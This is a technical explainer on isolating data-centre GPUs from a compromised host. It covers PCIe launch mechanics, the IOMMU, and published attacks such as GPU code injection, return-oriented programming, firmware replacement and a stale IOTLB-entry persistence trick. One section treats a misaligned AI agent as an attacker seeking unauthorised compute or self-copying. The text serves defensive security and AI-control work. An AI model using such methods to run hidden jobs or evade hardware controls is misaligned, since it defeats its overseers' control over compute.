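# Isolating GPUs at the bus: keeping a compromised host from running its own code on them

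## How a GPU receives data and code over the system bus

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Most large AI models train and run on GPUs. A GPU plugs into a host, which is the rest of the computer: the CPU, the main memory, the operating system, the firmware that starts the machine, and any software that divides the machine among users. The host starts the GPU's work and supplies its data, commands and programs. In most servers, all of these travel over the same system bus, PCIe (Peripheral Component Interconnect Express).

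Whoever controls the host therefore normally controls what the GPU runs, including an attacker who has taken over the host's operating system. The attacker may be malware, a rogue administrator or a misaligned AI (an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend). Isolating a GPU at the bus means placing a barrier between the host and the GPU that stops such an attacker from running its own code on the GPU.

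Quite a few existing mechanisms sit between the host and the GPU. Some protect the host's memory from a faulty or hostile GPU, and others keep the host from reading or altering what is on the GPU. Very few examine the program the GPU is about to run, partly because of how a GPU receives its work.

### The parts of the machine

The CPU runs the operating system and ordinary applications, whose code and data sit in main memory. A data-centre GPU has its own separate memory. Each NVIDIA H100 examined in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) has 80 GB. A GPU program is code for the GPU's compute cores, which do the arithmetic. Programmers call such a program a kernel, but from here on "kernel" means only the core of an operating system. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes a scheme in which every application starts on the CPU. Code on the CPU then copies data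 to the GPU, starts GPU programs and waits for them to finish.

A modern GPU also contains a few small control processors that its users never program. The code they run is called firmware. Gu and colleagues describe three of these processors on the H100. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which initialises the chip and manages its resources. The third, SEC2, takes part in several security functions. The GPU also has copy engines, which are circuits dedicated to moving blocks of memory from one place to another.

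The driver is the host software that operates the GPU. *The CUDA platform*, NVIDIA's introduction to its GPU programming software, likens it to "the operating system of the GPU". *Glider* (Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach, 2014) divides a GPU driver's duties into initialising the hardware (which includes loading firmware), managing it for applications, and keeping those applications apart. NVIDIA's driver has two halves, one inside the operating system and one that runs as a library within each application. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) reports that the library handles most requests and passes only operations that need the operating system's privileges, such as mapping memory, to the other half.

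Cloud providers usually add another layer, a hypervisor, which is software that divides one computer into virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor can assign a whole physical GPU to one virtual machine, whose driver then operates it. The hypervisor can still read and change everything in an ordinary virtual machine. In a confidential VM, the CPU hardware protects the virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor and the host's administrators. Devices cannot access that private memory either, so data bound for a GPU first goes, encrypted, into a staging buffer, a region of shared, unprotected memory.

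Efforts to protect this machinery commonly use digital signatures and authenticated encryption. A digital signature is a short string that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. Authenticated encryption uses a key shared by the sender and receiver to make the message unreadable to outsiders and to add a tag that stops matching if anyone alters the message on the way. NVIDIA signs its GPU firmware, and the H100's copy engines can decrypt and check data that arrives from a confidential VM. Neither technique shows whether a message is harmless, because a hostile program can be signed or encrypted in the same way as a benign one.

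### Two directions of traffic

A PCIe link consists of parallel lanes, typically sixteen for a GPU, and carries packets. Most packets are requests to read or write bytes at an address, and either end can send them.

The CPU accesses the GPU through a base address register (BAR). Each PCIe device has a few BARs, and each holds the starting address of a window, a range of addresses that the host has set aside for that device. Engineers also call the window itself a BAR. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, the operating system reads the address from the register and converts it to one that the CPU can use, and the driver maps that into its own address space. An ordinary CPU instruction that stores a value at one of the mapped addresses then produces a packet on the bus and changes something inside the GPU.

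On the H100, the first window, BAR0, spans 16 MB and gives access to the chip's control registers. GPU memory is also reachable through BARs. Gu and colleagues note that host administrators can freely read and change both the registers and the memory unless the chip's confidential computing mode is on.

Traffic in the other direction uses direct memory access (DMA). The driver prepares a buffer in main memory and gives the GPU its address, and the GPU reads or writes the buffer while the CPU does something else. The host must first enable DMA, which the Linux kernel documentation lists as the last step in bringing up a PCI device. From then on, the GPU's requests bypass the checks that the CPU applies to its own programs. Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, point out that the driver checks access rights in software when it maps main memory for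 the GPU. Only the IOMMU, a unit that translates and checks the addresses devices use, can check each later access, and the operating system decides whether and how to use it.

The CPU writes small items, mainly register values and queue entries, to the GPU through the BAR windows. These point the GPU to larger data and code, which it reads from host memory itself.

### One job from start to finish

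NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* teaches the launch sequence with a program that adds two vectors, or lists of numbers. If each list has a million four-byte numbers, it takes up 4 MB.

Before the application runs, a compiler turns the programmer's source into GPU code and stores it in the application's file next to the CPU code. The file may hold machine code for particular generations of GPU. It may also hold PTX, an intermediate form that the driver translates into machine code when the application runs. An application can also compile source while it is running. The final bytes of a GPU program may therefore not exist until moments before the launch, which makes them hard to approve in advance.

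Then the job itself:

1. The application requests three blocks of GPU memory, 4 MB each, for the two inputs and the sum. The driver chooses where they go and sets up the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses that programs use into physical locations.
2. The driver writes two copy commands, each with a source address, a destination and a length. A copy engine carries them out and pulls 8 MB out of main memory by DMA.
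3. The driver copies the compiled program into GPU memory, unless an earlier launch has already put it there.
4. The driver writes the arguments, which are the addresses of the three blocks and the length of the lists, 28 bytes in all. It adds the launch settings. These fix the number of threads, a thread being one run through the program, which here adds one pair of numbers. Threads come in blocks, and with NVIDIA's example figure of 256 to a block, a million additions take 3,907 blocks. That makes 1,000,192 threads. The program compares each thread's index with the length of the list, and the last 192 threads stop without doing anything.
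5. The driver puts the launch command into a command buffer and adds an entry to the command queue, the structure from which the GPU picks up its instructions. The entry is eight bytes long and gives the buffer's address and length.
6. The driver signals the GPU by writing the queue's number to a register in BAR0, which engineers call the doorbell.
7. The GPU reads the new entry, fetches the commands at that address, decodes them and passes the work to the right engine.
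8. The compute cores fetch the program from GPU memory and run it.
9. The GPU writes an agreed value to an agreed address to mark the end. The application, which has been waiting for that value, issues another copy command, and a copy engine sends the 4 MB sum back to main memory.

Steps 5 to 7 happen for the copies as well as the launch. A hardware manual that NVIDIA published for its Volta generation describes these steps, and Yan and colleagues traced the same sequence on an A40, a later Ampere card. AMD's GPUs work in much the same way. The Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues* describes a ring buffer, read and write pointers, and a doorbell in one of the device's BARs.

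On the A40 machine, the command queue was in GPU memory and the command buffer was in main memory. So for each launch, the CPU wrote the queue entry across the bus through a BAR window, and the GPU then fetched the commands across the bus by DMA. The doorbell write contains only a queue number, and if that queue has nothing new in it, the GPU moves on to the next queue.

Copying takes most of the time. Yan and colleagues measured 347 microseconds for a transfer of 8 MiB, slightly more than the combined size of the two vectors, over a sixteen-lane PCIe 4.0 link. Copying the inputs therefore takes about a third of a millisecond, and copying the sum back takes about half that if transfers are equally fast in both directions. PCIe 5.0 doubles the signalling rate, which would at best halve these times.

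The commands are much smaller than the data. In the trace that Yan and colleagues printed, a 64 MiB copy takes fifteen four-byte words of commands. Launching one small GPU program through CUDA's mechanism for prepared sequences took about 330 bytes of commands. A program as simple as vector addition compiles to a few kilobytes at most, so the commands and code for this job are a tiny fraction of the 12 MB of numbers that cross the bus. Throttling the link would therefore hurt honest users but barely hinder someone sending the GPU a different program.

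The half of the driver that runs inside the application performs steps 5 and 6 directly, without calling the operating system. NVIDIA designed it that way for speed. A monitor that relies on ordinary system calls would therefore miss most launches. Yan and colleagues could observe launches and read a complete set of commands only after they modified the other half of the driver to pause the CPU at every doorbell write. They also bypassed NVIDIA's library and placed their own commands in the buffer and the queue, and the GPU carried them out.

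### The kinds of content, and why they look alike

The vector example involves seven kinds of content, if one counts what the host sent to start the GPU in the first place.

| Content | Size in the example | How it gets there | What the GPU does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data | 8 MB in, 4 MB back | A copy engine moves it by DMA | Compute cores calculate with it |
| GPU program | A few kilobytes at most | The driver copies it into GPU memory before the launch | Compute cores execute it |
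| Arguments | 28 bytes | The driver writes them for the launch | The program uses them to find its data |
| Launch settings | A few numbers | The driver writes them for the launch | The GPU creates that many threads |
| Commands | About 60 bytes for a large copy, 330 for a launch | The GPU fetches them after the doorbell write | The GPU decodes them and starts the right engine |
| Page tables | Grows with the memory in use | The driver sets them up in GPU memory or main memory | The GPU's memory unit translates addresses with them |
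| Firmware | Tens of megabytes, at start-up | Control processors copy it from main memory | Control processors execute it |

The commands in the example go to the compute cores and copy engines, but the driver also sends management requests to the GPU System Processor. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* describes a separate pair of message queues for this processor, and Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of these requests. NVIDIA also ships much of the GPU's firmware with the driver. At start-up, the driver places the firmware images in unprotected main memory, and the GPU's control processors check the signatures before running them. The much earlier cards that Zhu and colleagues studied also received new code for their small processors every time the driver initialised them.

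User data can also cross the bus without a copy command, while a GPU program is running. The driver can map part of main memory so that the program reads it directly over the bus. CUDA also offers unified memory, in which the driver or the hardware moves data to whichever processor accesses it. In both cases, the application issues no command that marks when the transfer happens.

The bus does not carry the labels in the left-hand column. A PCIe write packet has an address, a length and a payload, but no field that marks the payload as numbers or instructions. For example, the trace from Yan and colleagues contains the word 04000000 in hexadecimal. It follows a header that addresses the copy engine's settings, in the position for a length, so the GPU treats it as a length of 67,108,864 bytes. In one of the vectors, the same four bytes would be a number, roughly 1.5 × 10⁻³⁶. For copies smaller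 than 24 KiB, the driver on that machine even put the data in the command buffer itself, directly after the command that gave its destination.

A GPU program reaches GPU memory as a block of bytes, just as a vector does, and becomes code when a launch command gives its address to the compute cores. The cores then run any bytes that fit the encoding of their instruction set, which, as NVIDIA explains in an introduction to PTX, specifies what each instruction does and how it is represented in binary.

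NVIDIA promises compatibility only for machine code produced by its own tools, but the hardware does not enforce this support policy. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) wrote their own machine-code generator for NVIDIA's A100 and ran its output on the card. Their purpose was defensive, to check what a GPU was executing without special hardware support, but the card did not distinguish their code from code produced by NVIDIA's tools.

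A guard on the bus would have to track every block of bytes that enters GPU memory, decode the commands, and work out which block the next launch will run. It would also have to follow the page tables, because a changed entry can put different bytes behind the same address. On Volta, according to NVIDIA's memory manual, the top level of those tables can sit in either GPU memory or main memory, so the guard could not rely on finding them in one place. Inspecting the program alone would not be enough, because, as Ivanov and colleagues observe, an attacker on the path between host and GPU can control which program address the GPU runs and which arguments it receives without changing the program's own bytes.

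The command format is also only partly documented. NVIDIA publishes enough of it to identify copies and queue entries, but Yan and colleagues found that many commands in the launches they recorded used internal terms with no public explanation, and they chose not to guess what those terms meant. A GPU's manufacturer is much better placed than an outsider to build such a guard, because it knows the format and can put the check after the point where the GPU decodes commands.

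Even if code could be perfectly separated from data, approving GPU programs would restrict the operations a GPU performs but not fully determine what it computes, because some data controls what the program reading it does. For example, a GPU program can be an interpreter, which carries out instructions it reads from its input. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces, are a milder and far more common case. They cross the bus as user data and determine how the model behaves, yet the GPU program that multiplies them can be identical for a harmless model and a dangerous one.

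### Other ways in

The host's PCIe traffic is the main route into a GPU, but there are others, such as NVLink. This proprietary NVIDIA link lets GPUs exchange data directly, and in some systems it also replaces PCIe between CPU and GPU. A server may therefore still be exposed if one GPU has a strong barrier but a neighbour without one can write into that GPU's memory.

Other PCIe devices can also communicate with a GPU. Zhu and colleagues described how NVIDIA's software let GPU programs exchange data with a network card without involving the CPU. Large AI clusters rely on this kind of transfer, so blocking it outright would hurt their performance.

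The last route is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's circuit board that lets administrators operate the machine remotely, even when its main CPU is off. Gu and colleagues list it among the interfaces an attacker could use to access a GPU's configuration. A filter in the GPU's PCIe slot would catch the network card's traffic, which arrives over the same bus. It would miss traffic over NVLink, and traffic from the management controller wherever that controller has its own wiring to the GPU.

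## What a compromised host can do to an unprotected GPU

An attacker who controls the host does not need to find a flaw in the GPU, because the host normally programs it. A privileged operating system fully controls the bus and the GPU driver, so it can compromise the code and data on the GPU (Jang, 2019).

GPU researchers routinely use this power. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, copied a card's memory by DMA with a tool they wrote, then rebuilt the page tables from the copy. Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, dumped the entire memory of a Quadro T400. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, patched NVIDIA's open-source driver to report where it put page tables. All three teams had ordinary administrator privileges, which malware also gains when it takes over a host.

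### The points of control

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), an early design for shielding GPU work from its host, lists what an attacker can do with the driver, the operating system and the hypervisor. The table below covers the same three components and adds the libraries and the compiler.

| Point of control | What it gives an attacker | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | Turning the GPU's engines on and off, and pointing the GPU to new command queues | Operating system kernel and hypervisor; an ordinary process gets only the doorbell |
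| GPU memory | Reading or changing weights, inputs, results and loaded programs | A process for its own memory; kernel and hypervisor for everyone's |
| Command queue | Starting any program with any arguments, and copying memory in or out | A process for its own queue; kernel and hypervisor for everyone's |
| GPU page tables | Access to another user's memory, or a different program behind an unchanged address | Kernel and hypervisor |
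| Driver and libraries | Control of every later job, and of what applications learn about the GPU | A process for its own copy of the libraries; root and above for everything |
| Compiler | Altered GPU programs from unaltered source code | A process for its own programs; root and above for everyone's |
| Program in transit | Replacing a program on its way to GPU memory | Kernel, hypervisor, or someone with hardware on the bus |

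The page tables are probably the least obvious means of attack. Volos and colleagues describe a chain of structures in which a control area points to a description of each command queue, the description points to a page directory, and the directory points to the page tables. The driver writes every link over the bus, so a hostile driver can connect a victim's memory to its own queue while the victim's program keeps running without an error.

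An attacker can gain similar power with less effort through the command queue, just by changing the program address in a launch command. The GPU then runs the program at the new address, while the victim's program stays in memory unaltered.

An attacker who controls the driver can also falsify what it reports to applications. Applications rely on the driver to learn whether a job has finished, how busy the GPU is and whether the driver has wiped the GPU's memory. Software on the host has no independent way to check these reports.

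The compiler matters because the host may turn PTX into machine code just before a launch. Even if a developer signs the source code and the PTX, and a customer checks both signatures, a tampered compiler could still produce machine code that does something else. An approval scheme therefore has to cover the final machine code or trust whatever produces it.

Protecting only the CPU side does not help much either. Volos and colleagues describe an application that runs inside an enclave, a region of memory that the CPU closes to the operating system, and uses an ordinary GPU to multiply two matrices. Once the matrices reach the GPU, an attacker with privileged access to the server can recover both the inputs and the result.

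### How far each attacker gets

*SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 51 designs for protecting GPUs and other accelerators. The attackers it describes range from an ordinary application to a hypervisor, and from those using only software to those with physical access.

Lin and colleagues call a party privileged on the GPU if it can do what the driver inside the operating system can, such as access any GPU memory or issue control commands. An ordinary process lacks this privilege, but if its account has access to the GPU, it can run any GPU program within its own memory. Malware that runs under the same account as a model server can often do more, because it can usually change that account's files, including any GPU libraries among them.

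The separation between processes has also been weaker on GPUs than on CPUs. In *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) note that GPUs have historically been more prone to leaving one program's data in memory where the next program can read it. They consider NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which runs several applications on one GPU at once, unsuitable for customers who do not trust each other. Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a way for different users to share a GPU in container deployments.

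**Root** is the administrator's account on Linux. It can replace the driver's files and the shared libraries, and read the memory of other processes. On many machines it can also load new code into the operating system's kernel, and from there take full control of the GPU. Some hosts accept only signed kernel code, which makes this harder.

An attacker who controls the **operating system kernel** controls everything in the table for a GPU that the operating system manages. The main exception is firmware that the GPU itself checks.

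Even with a clean operating system, a cloud customer's ordinary virtual machine can still be exposed to the hypervisor beneath it. Some GPUs can divide themselves in hardware among several virtual machines, but Volos and colleagues point out that this does not stop a hostile hypervisor, because the hypervisor decides which slice belongs to which machine.

Someone with physical access to the server can attach equipment that reads the PCIe link and the memory bus. In the threat model of Ivanov and colleagues, such an attacker can also inject packets anywhere on the path between host and GPU. Volos and colleagues assume the attacker cannot get inside the chip package. Server GPUs often have memory stacked inside the package and connected through silicon, which is extremely hard to tap. Cards with separate memory chips on the circuit board lack this protection. Wang and colleagues found that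 many of the designs they surveyed do not encrypt memory and so cannot defend against physical attacks.

Malware or a misaligned AI could reach every level except the last on its own. For physical access, it would need a human accomplice or equipment already in place that it could operate remotely.

### Injecting code without controlling the host

Guo and colleagues studied an attacker who is a remote customer of a server that runs a neural network. The attacker can only choose what input to send, and has no account on the host or control over it.

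The attack depends on a buffer overflow, a common bug in which a program writes past the end of the space it reserved for some data. If the overflow overwrites a return address, which records where the program should continue after it finishes a function, whoever supplied the data can choose what runs next. Most CPU systems limit the damage by preventing a page of memory from being both writable and executable.

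Guo and colleagues tested five NVIDIA cards (a V100, an RTX 2070, an RTX 3080, an A100 and an RTX 4090) with drivers released between July 2021 and March 2024. All of them ran data as code and let programs overwrite code. Three studies from 2016 and 2021 had concluded that attackers could not inject code into NVIDIA GPUs this way, because return addresses were stored in a hidden location and code was separate from data. Those studies used generations older than Volta, which NVIDIA released in 2017 with a new instruction format.

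Part of this problem is fairly simple to fix. NVIDIA's page table entries include a read-only bit, which the driver left unset even for pages of code. When the researchers set it, it blocked writes. The entries have no bit to stop the GPU from running data as code, so enforcing that half of the CPU's rule requires changing the page table format.

To measure the harm, Guo and colleagues ran four image classifiers in a virtual machine on an A100, using NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines. They planted an overflow in a matrix multiplication routine and sent it an oversized input, which injected code that overwrote weights in the model's first layer.

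| Model | Accuracy before | 10% of first-layer weights overwritten | All first-layer weights overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| VGG-19 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 9.66% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.97% | 58.21% | 44.35% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.64% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

The first two models choose among ten classes and the last two among a thousand, so three of the four did about as well as random guessing. Because the server keeps its weights in memory between requests, one malicious request spoils the answers for every later customer.

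The attack has limits. The compiler often keeps return addresses in registers, where an overflow cannot overwrite them. The injected code also runs inside the victim's program, so it can access only that program's memory and does not gain the driver's privileges.

The biggest reservation about the study is that its bug was planted. Guo and colleagues knew of no such overflow in the real machine learning frameworks and left the search for one to others. They cited an earlier check of 175 GPU programs that found 13 overflows in 7 of them. More recent work makes their assumption of such a bug look reasonable. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) describes a tool built at NVIDIA that feeds a program many generated inputs and checks for errors. It found 43 unknown bugs in 14 CUDA programs, 19 of them in commercial libraries, and developers had fixed 40 by publication.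 The targets included NVIDIA's libraries for JPEG and TIFF images, which may well process files from strangers. Not every such bug leads to an attack, though, and the 43 include timing errors and reads of uninitialised memory as well as illegal memory accesses.

Stopping GPUs from running data as code would not be enough to protect them. Roels and colleagues assumed a GPU with that protection and attacked it using return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of code already in memory, so the attacker doesn't need to inject new instructions. Each fragment ends by jumping to the next. Guo and colleagues had found 52 usable fragments in the library code that every CUDA program loads, too few for general computation. Roels and colleagues found 278 on the Quadro T400 and showed that they are enough for arbitrary computation.

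A scheme that approves GPU programs by their bytes can miss this kind of attack. Every instruction comes from NVIDIA's own library, so a signature check at loading time would pass. The attacker's program is effectively a list of addresses, which arrives as user data.

Roels and colleagues found weaknesses in existing defences. NVIDIA's compiler can place a secret value next to the return address to reveal an overflow, but it left some vulnerable functions without one. When the check failed, the application on the host kept running, which gives an attacker more chances to guess the value. Finding the bugs before an attacker does may be more practical. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 study, describes a memory error detector that works on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs and slowed 44 test programs by 13% on average. Such a detector protects a program from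 hostile input, but a compromised host could turn it off.

Bugs in GPU programs can also endanger the host. In *GHost in the Shell*, Roh, Choi and colleagues present an attack that starts on the GPU and reaches the host through a feature of recent Linux kernels and NVIDIA drivers that lets GPU programs access host memory directly.

### What an attacker might want

**Model weights.** A compromised host rarely needs to attack the GPU to steal weights, because it usually loads them from storage and sends them to the GPU. GPU memory becomes a more attractive target when the owner keeps the weights encrypted everywhere else. Stealing them only requires reading that memory, so the model keeps working normally and its outputs don't reveal the theft.

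An attacker can change a model's outputs by altering its weights, as in the experiments above, or the program that uses them. Lin and colleagues altered a single branch in the GPU's copy of NVIDIA's matrix library and cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. Neither kind of attack changes the files on disk, so checking them against a known fingerprint would not detect it. A collapse in accuracy is easy to notice, but a model that gives wrong answers only to certain questions would be much harder to catch and more useful to a patient attacker.

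**Stealing computing power** takes the least privilege, since any account with GPU access can start a job. The attacker might mine cryptocurrency or run a model the owner has not approved. An attacker who also controls the driver could hide the job from the usage figures, but its power use would still show on the electricity meter.

Antivirus software scans main memory but generally not a GPU's own memory, so malware could hide there. According to PC Gamer's *AMD, Nvidia, and Intel GPUs could be capable of hosting malicious code*, a seller on a hacking forum offered a technique for storing code in GPU memory and running it from there, and claimed to have tested it on five Intel, AMD and NVIDIA graphics chips. The only evidence for this was the seller's own description. Jellyfish, an older project, is better documented. It is a published proof of concept for a rootkit (malware that conceals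 itself and keeps privileged access) that runs on AMD and NVIDIA cards under Linux.

Malware hiding on a GPU normally needs a companion program on the host, which security tools can look for, because a GPU program cannot open files or network connections by itself. GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so reflashing the card, which PC Gamer suggests removal might require, would matter only for malware in the card's permanent firmware storage. Zhu and colleagues' 2017 attacks targeted the firmware of the GPU's control processors, which antivirus software is even less likely to inspect.

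### A misaligned AI as the attacker

A misaligned AI could have any of these aims. Computing power would be especially useful to it, because it needs GPUs to run copies of itself. Unlike most malware, it might not have to break in to get the access that an ordinary process has. A developer who uses an AI agent for research may give it an account, the ability to write code and permission to start GPU jobs.

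*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft shaped partly by security staff from frontier AI companies, classifies models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a distinct kind of insider threat. This classification reflects a judgement about what to prepare for and does not establish how likely such behaviour is.

The technical evidence is more direct, though it doesn't address motives. Lin and colleagues used an unprivileged GPU program to gain root access to the host by inducing memory faults on an RTX A6000 with error correction turned off. A misaligned agent with GPU access would start from the same position. If it wanted only computing power, it might not need root access. Its unauthorised jobs could use the same GPU programs as its assigned work, in which case a barrier at the bus would have to tell them apart by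 their data or by who requested them.

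## The IOMMU and page tables: which direction they guard

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) controls which parts of main memory a device can read and write by DMA. Server CPUs normally include one. It mainly protects the host from its devices, because it checks a GPU's requests to main memory but not the CPU's writes to the GPU, which take a different path.

A compromised operating system can therefore program a GPU about as easily with the IOMMU on as with it off. The IOMMU helps more against such an attacker when a trusted hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and controls the tables that the IOMMU and the CPU use.

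### How the IOMMU checks a request

During DMA, a device uses device addresses, which the IOMMU maps to physical addresses in main memory, much as the CPU maps addresses for ordinary programs. A check goes like this:

1. The GPU sends a request to read or write at some address. The packet also carries the GPU's identifier, a 16-bit number that combines its bus, device and function numbers.
2. The IOMMU uses the identifier to find the page tables for that GPU. Each device can have its own tables, so the same address can lead to different memory for a GPU and a network card.
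3. The IOMMU splits the address into a page number and an offset within the page, and looks up the page number. It keeps recent results in a small cache, the IOTLB, which saves it from reading the tables in main memory every time.
4. If the tables have an entry for the page and the entry permits this kind of access, the IOMMU swaps in the physical page number and lets the request through.
5. If not, it blocks the request and logs a fault for the operating system.

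Suppose a GPU needs to read a command buffer in physical page 7F3C5 of main memory. Pages are usually 4,096 bytes long, so the last three digits of a hexadecimal address are the offset within the page, and the digits before them are the page number. The operating system adds an entry to the GPU's tables that maps device page 10002 to physical page 7F3C5 and permits only reads.

The GPU now sends a read request for 64 bytes at 10002A40. The IOMMU finds the entry for page 10002, replaces that number with 7F3C5 and keeps the offset A40. The GPU receives the 64 bytes stored at physical address 7F3C5A40.

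Then the GPU tries to read 7F3C6000, the physical address of the next page, which might hold another user's password. The IOMMU treats this as a device address, finds no entry for page 7F3C6 and blocks the read. With the IOMMU off, the GPU would have received the page's contents. A write to 10002A40 would also fail, because the entry for page 10002 permits only reads.

### Why the host can still write to the GPU

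When the CPU writes to a GPU, it checks the access against its own page tables. Suppose the host has placed the GPU's 16 MB register window, BAR0, at physical addresses D0000000 to D0FFFFFF. A program can write to a register only if the CPU's page tables map one of the program's addresses to that range. If they do, the write leaves the CPU as a packet addressed to the GPU. The IOMMU's tables aren't used, because they translate addresses for requests from devices, and this request comes from the CPU.

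The operating system's kernel writes the CPU's page tables. It can use them to keep ordinary programs away from most of the GPU's registers, but a compromised kernel can map the whole register window into any program's address space.

When the GPU fetches commands and programs from main memory, the IOMMU checks only the address and type of access of each request. In the example above, an attacker who controls the kernel could overwrite the command buffer in page 7F3C5. The GPU would still request the same address, and the IOMMU would allow the read.

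The kernel usually also controls the IOMMU, so a compromised kernel can add or remove entries in the IOMMU's tables, or stop using it.

### What a trusted hypervisor can do with the tables

A hypervisor changes who controls the tables. The operating system inside a virtual machine, known as the guest, still has its own page tables, but the addresses they produce are not yet real ones. The CPU translates them again through second-level page tables, which only the hypervisor can change. (Intel calls these extended page tables, and AMD calls them nested page tables.)

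| Access | Tables that check it | Controlled by, without a hypervisor | Controlled by, with a hypervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU writes to a BAR window | CPU page tables | Operating system kernel | Guest kernel for the first level, hypervisor for the second |
| GPU reads or writes main memory | IOMMU page tables | Operating system kernel | Hypervisor |
| GPU program uses GPU memory | GPU page tables | GPU driver | GPU driver, normally in the guest |

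The hypervisor can withhold a BAR window from the guest by leaving it out of the second-level tables. If the guest's kernel then tries to write to a GPU register, its own page tables permit the write, but the lookup in the second-level tables fails. The CPU pauses the guest and passes control to the hypervisor, which can drop the write or examine it and carry it out itself. The hypervisor can choose which pages to withhold, so of the 4,096 4 KB pages in BAR0, it could map only the one with the doorbell.

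The hypervisor can also use the IOMMU to restrict where the GPU fetches its commands and code. The usual setup for a GPU assigned to a virtual machine instead lets the GPU access all of that machine's memory and no other memory, which protects the hypervisor and the other virtual machines. But a compromised guest can still put any commands it wants in its own memory, and the GPU can fetch them.

In a stricter setup, the hypervisor would reserve some pages for commands and GPU programs, let a trusted component fill them, and use the second-level tables to make them read-only for the guest. The IOMMU would let the GPU read these pages and a separate set of data pages that the guest can write to.

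This setup needs both halves. A guest that still has a BAR window onto GPU memory can write a program there directly, without using main memory. If the guest can't use the windows but can write the commands, it can copy a hostile program into GPU memory as data and then launch it, because the GPUs that Guo and colleagues tested run data as code. So the trusted component has to check the commands as well as the programs.

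Other code must take over the work that the guest's driver used to do with the registers and page tables, and that code joins the trusted base. If the hypervisor has to approve every launch, the system also loses the speed that NVIDIA gained by letting applications ring the doorbell directly. The whole approach depends on a trustworthy hypervisor, which a cloud customer may not want to assume. Trusted I/O schemes instead use the IOMMU to help control which devices can access a confidential VM's memory.

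**Other devices** need separate treatment. Several PCIe devices often share one link to the CPU through a switch, which can forward a packet straight from one device to another. The IOMMU is on the CPU's side of that link, so the packet would not pass through it. A hostile network card could therefore write into the BAR window of a GPU under the same switch.

PCIe access control services (ACS), a set of controls in switches and in the CPU's own PCIe ports, can prevent this. One control redirects packets between devices up towards the CPU, where the IOMMU checks them against the sender's tables. If the network card's tables have no entry for the GPU's window, the write fails. Another control rejects packets whose sender identifier does not belong to the part of the bus they came from, which makes it harder for one device to use another's permissions. ACS can also block packets marked as already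 translated. Some devices get translations from the IOMMU in advance and use this marking to skip the lookup later, but a hostile device could abuse it.

On a machine without a hypervisor, the kernel configures ACS, as it does the IOMMU, so a compromised kernel can turn the redirection off. The redirection also reduces performance, because it lengthens the path between GPUs and network cards that exchange a lot of data. An operator could give a network card an entry for a GPU's window, but an attacker could then reach the GPU through that card. ACS has no effect on NVLink.

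### Two attacks from 2017

Zhu and colleagues showed how much the IOMMU depends on the software that manages it. They assumed an attacker who used another flaw to briefly load code into the kernel, then returned to ordinary user privileges. The attacker wanted to leave behind a way to keep reading and changing main memory through the GPU, where security tools were unlikely to look.

The first attack altered NVIDIA's running driver in memory. After a secret sequence of calls, the altered driver skipped its access check and mapped any page of main memory for an unprivileged GPU program. The researchers used this to raise a process's privileges and to change program code that was supposed to be read-only.

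Their second attack replaced the firmware on a control processor inside a Tesla C2075, an early NVIDIA data-centre card. This processor could access main memory by itself. The added code took only 4 KB, and the researchers found no trace of it in main memory or GPU memory. They built the complete attack on nouveau, an open-source driver. They confirmed only that they could insert simple code into NVIDIA's own firmware. NVIDIA began requiring signatures on this firmware with its Maxwell generation, which made such replacement much harder.

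Both attacks needed free access to main memory, so the IOMMU stood in the way, at least on machines that used it. Many didn't. Ubuntu 15.04, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and several other Linux distributions shipped with Intel's IOMMU disabled, partly because it slowed devices down and partly because direct transfers between NVIDIA GPUs did not work with it. The outcome depended on the mode:

| IOMMU mode | What Linux did | Did the attacks work? |
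|---|---|---|
| Disabled | No checks | Yes |
| Pass-through | Used device addresses as physical addresses, with no checks | Yes |
| Deferred | Cleared the whole IOTLB once 250 removed entries had built up, or after 10 milliseconds | No |
| Strict | Cleared each removed entry from the IOTLB immediately, and left the others | Yes |

The attack exploited strict mode, which was considered the safest because in deferred mode a device can keep using a page for up to 10 milliseconds after losing permission. The attack added a malicious entry to the IOMMU's tables, had the GPU use it once so that the translation entered the IOTLB, and then erased the entry. Strict mode never cleared the cached copy, and anyone who inspected the tables would have found nothing wrong. If a machine was in deferred mode, the Linux default when the IOMMU was on, the attacker could switch it to strict mode by changing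 one kernel variable.

The translation stayed in the cache until other traffic pushed it out. It still worked after a day on a machine with only an idle remote login, and after an hour with web radio playing. With video streaming at about 2 megabits per second it lasted a minute, though using it once a minute kept it available for an hour. Higher-quality video defeated the attack. A busy AI server moves far more data than that, so the attack would probably not last long there.

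Zhu and colleagues wrote in a preprint that existing IOMMUs could have stopped all of their attacks, and that the weakness was in how version 3.16 of the Linux kernel managed the IOMMUs.

### The Rowhammer attacks of 2026

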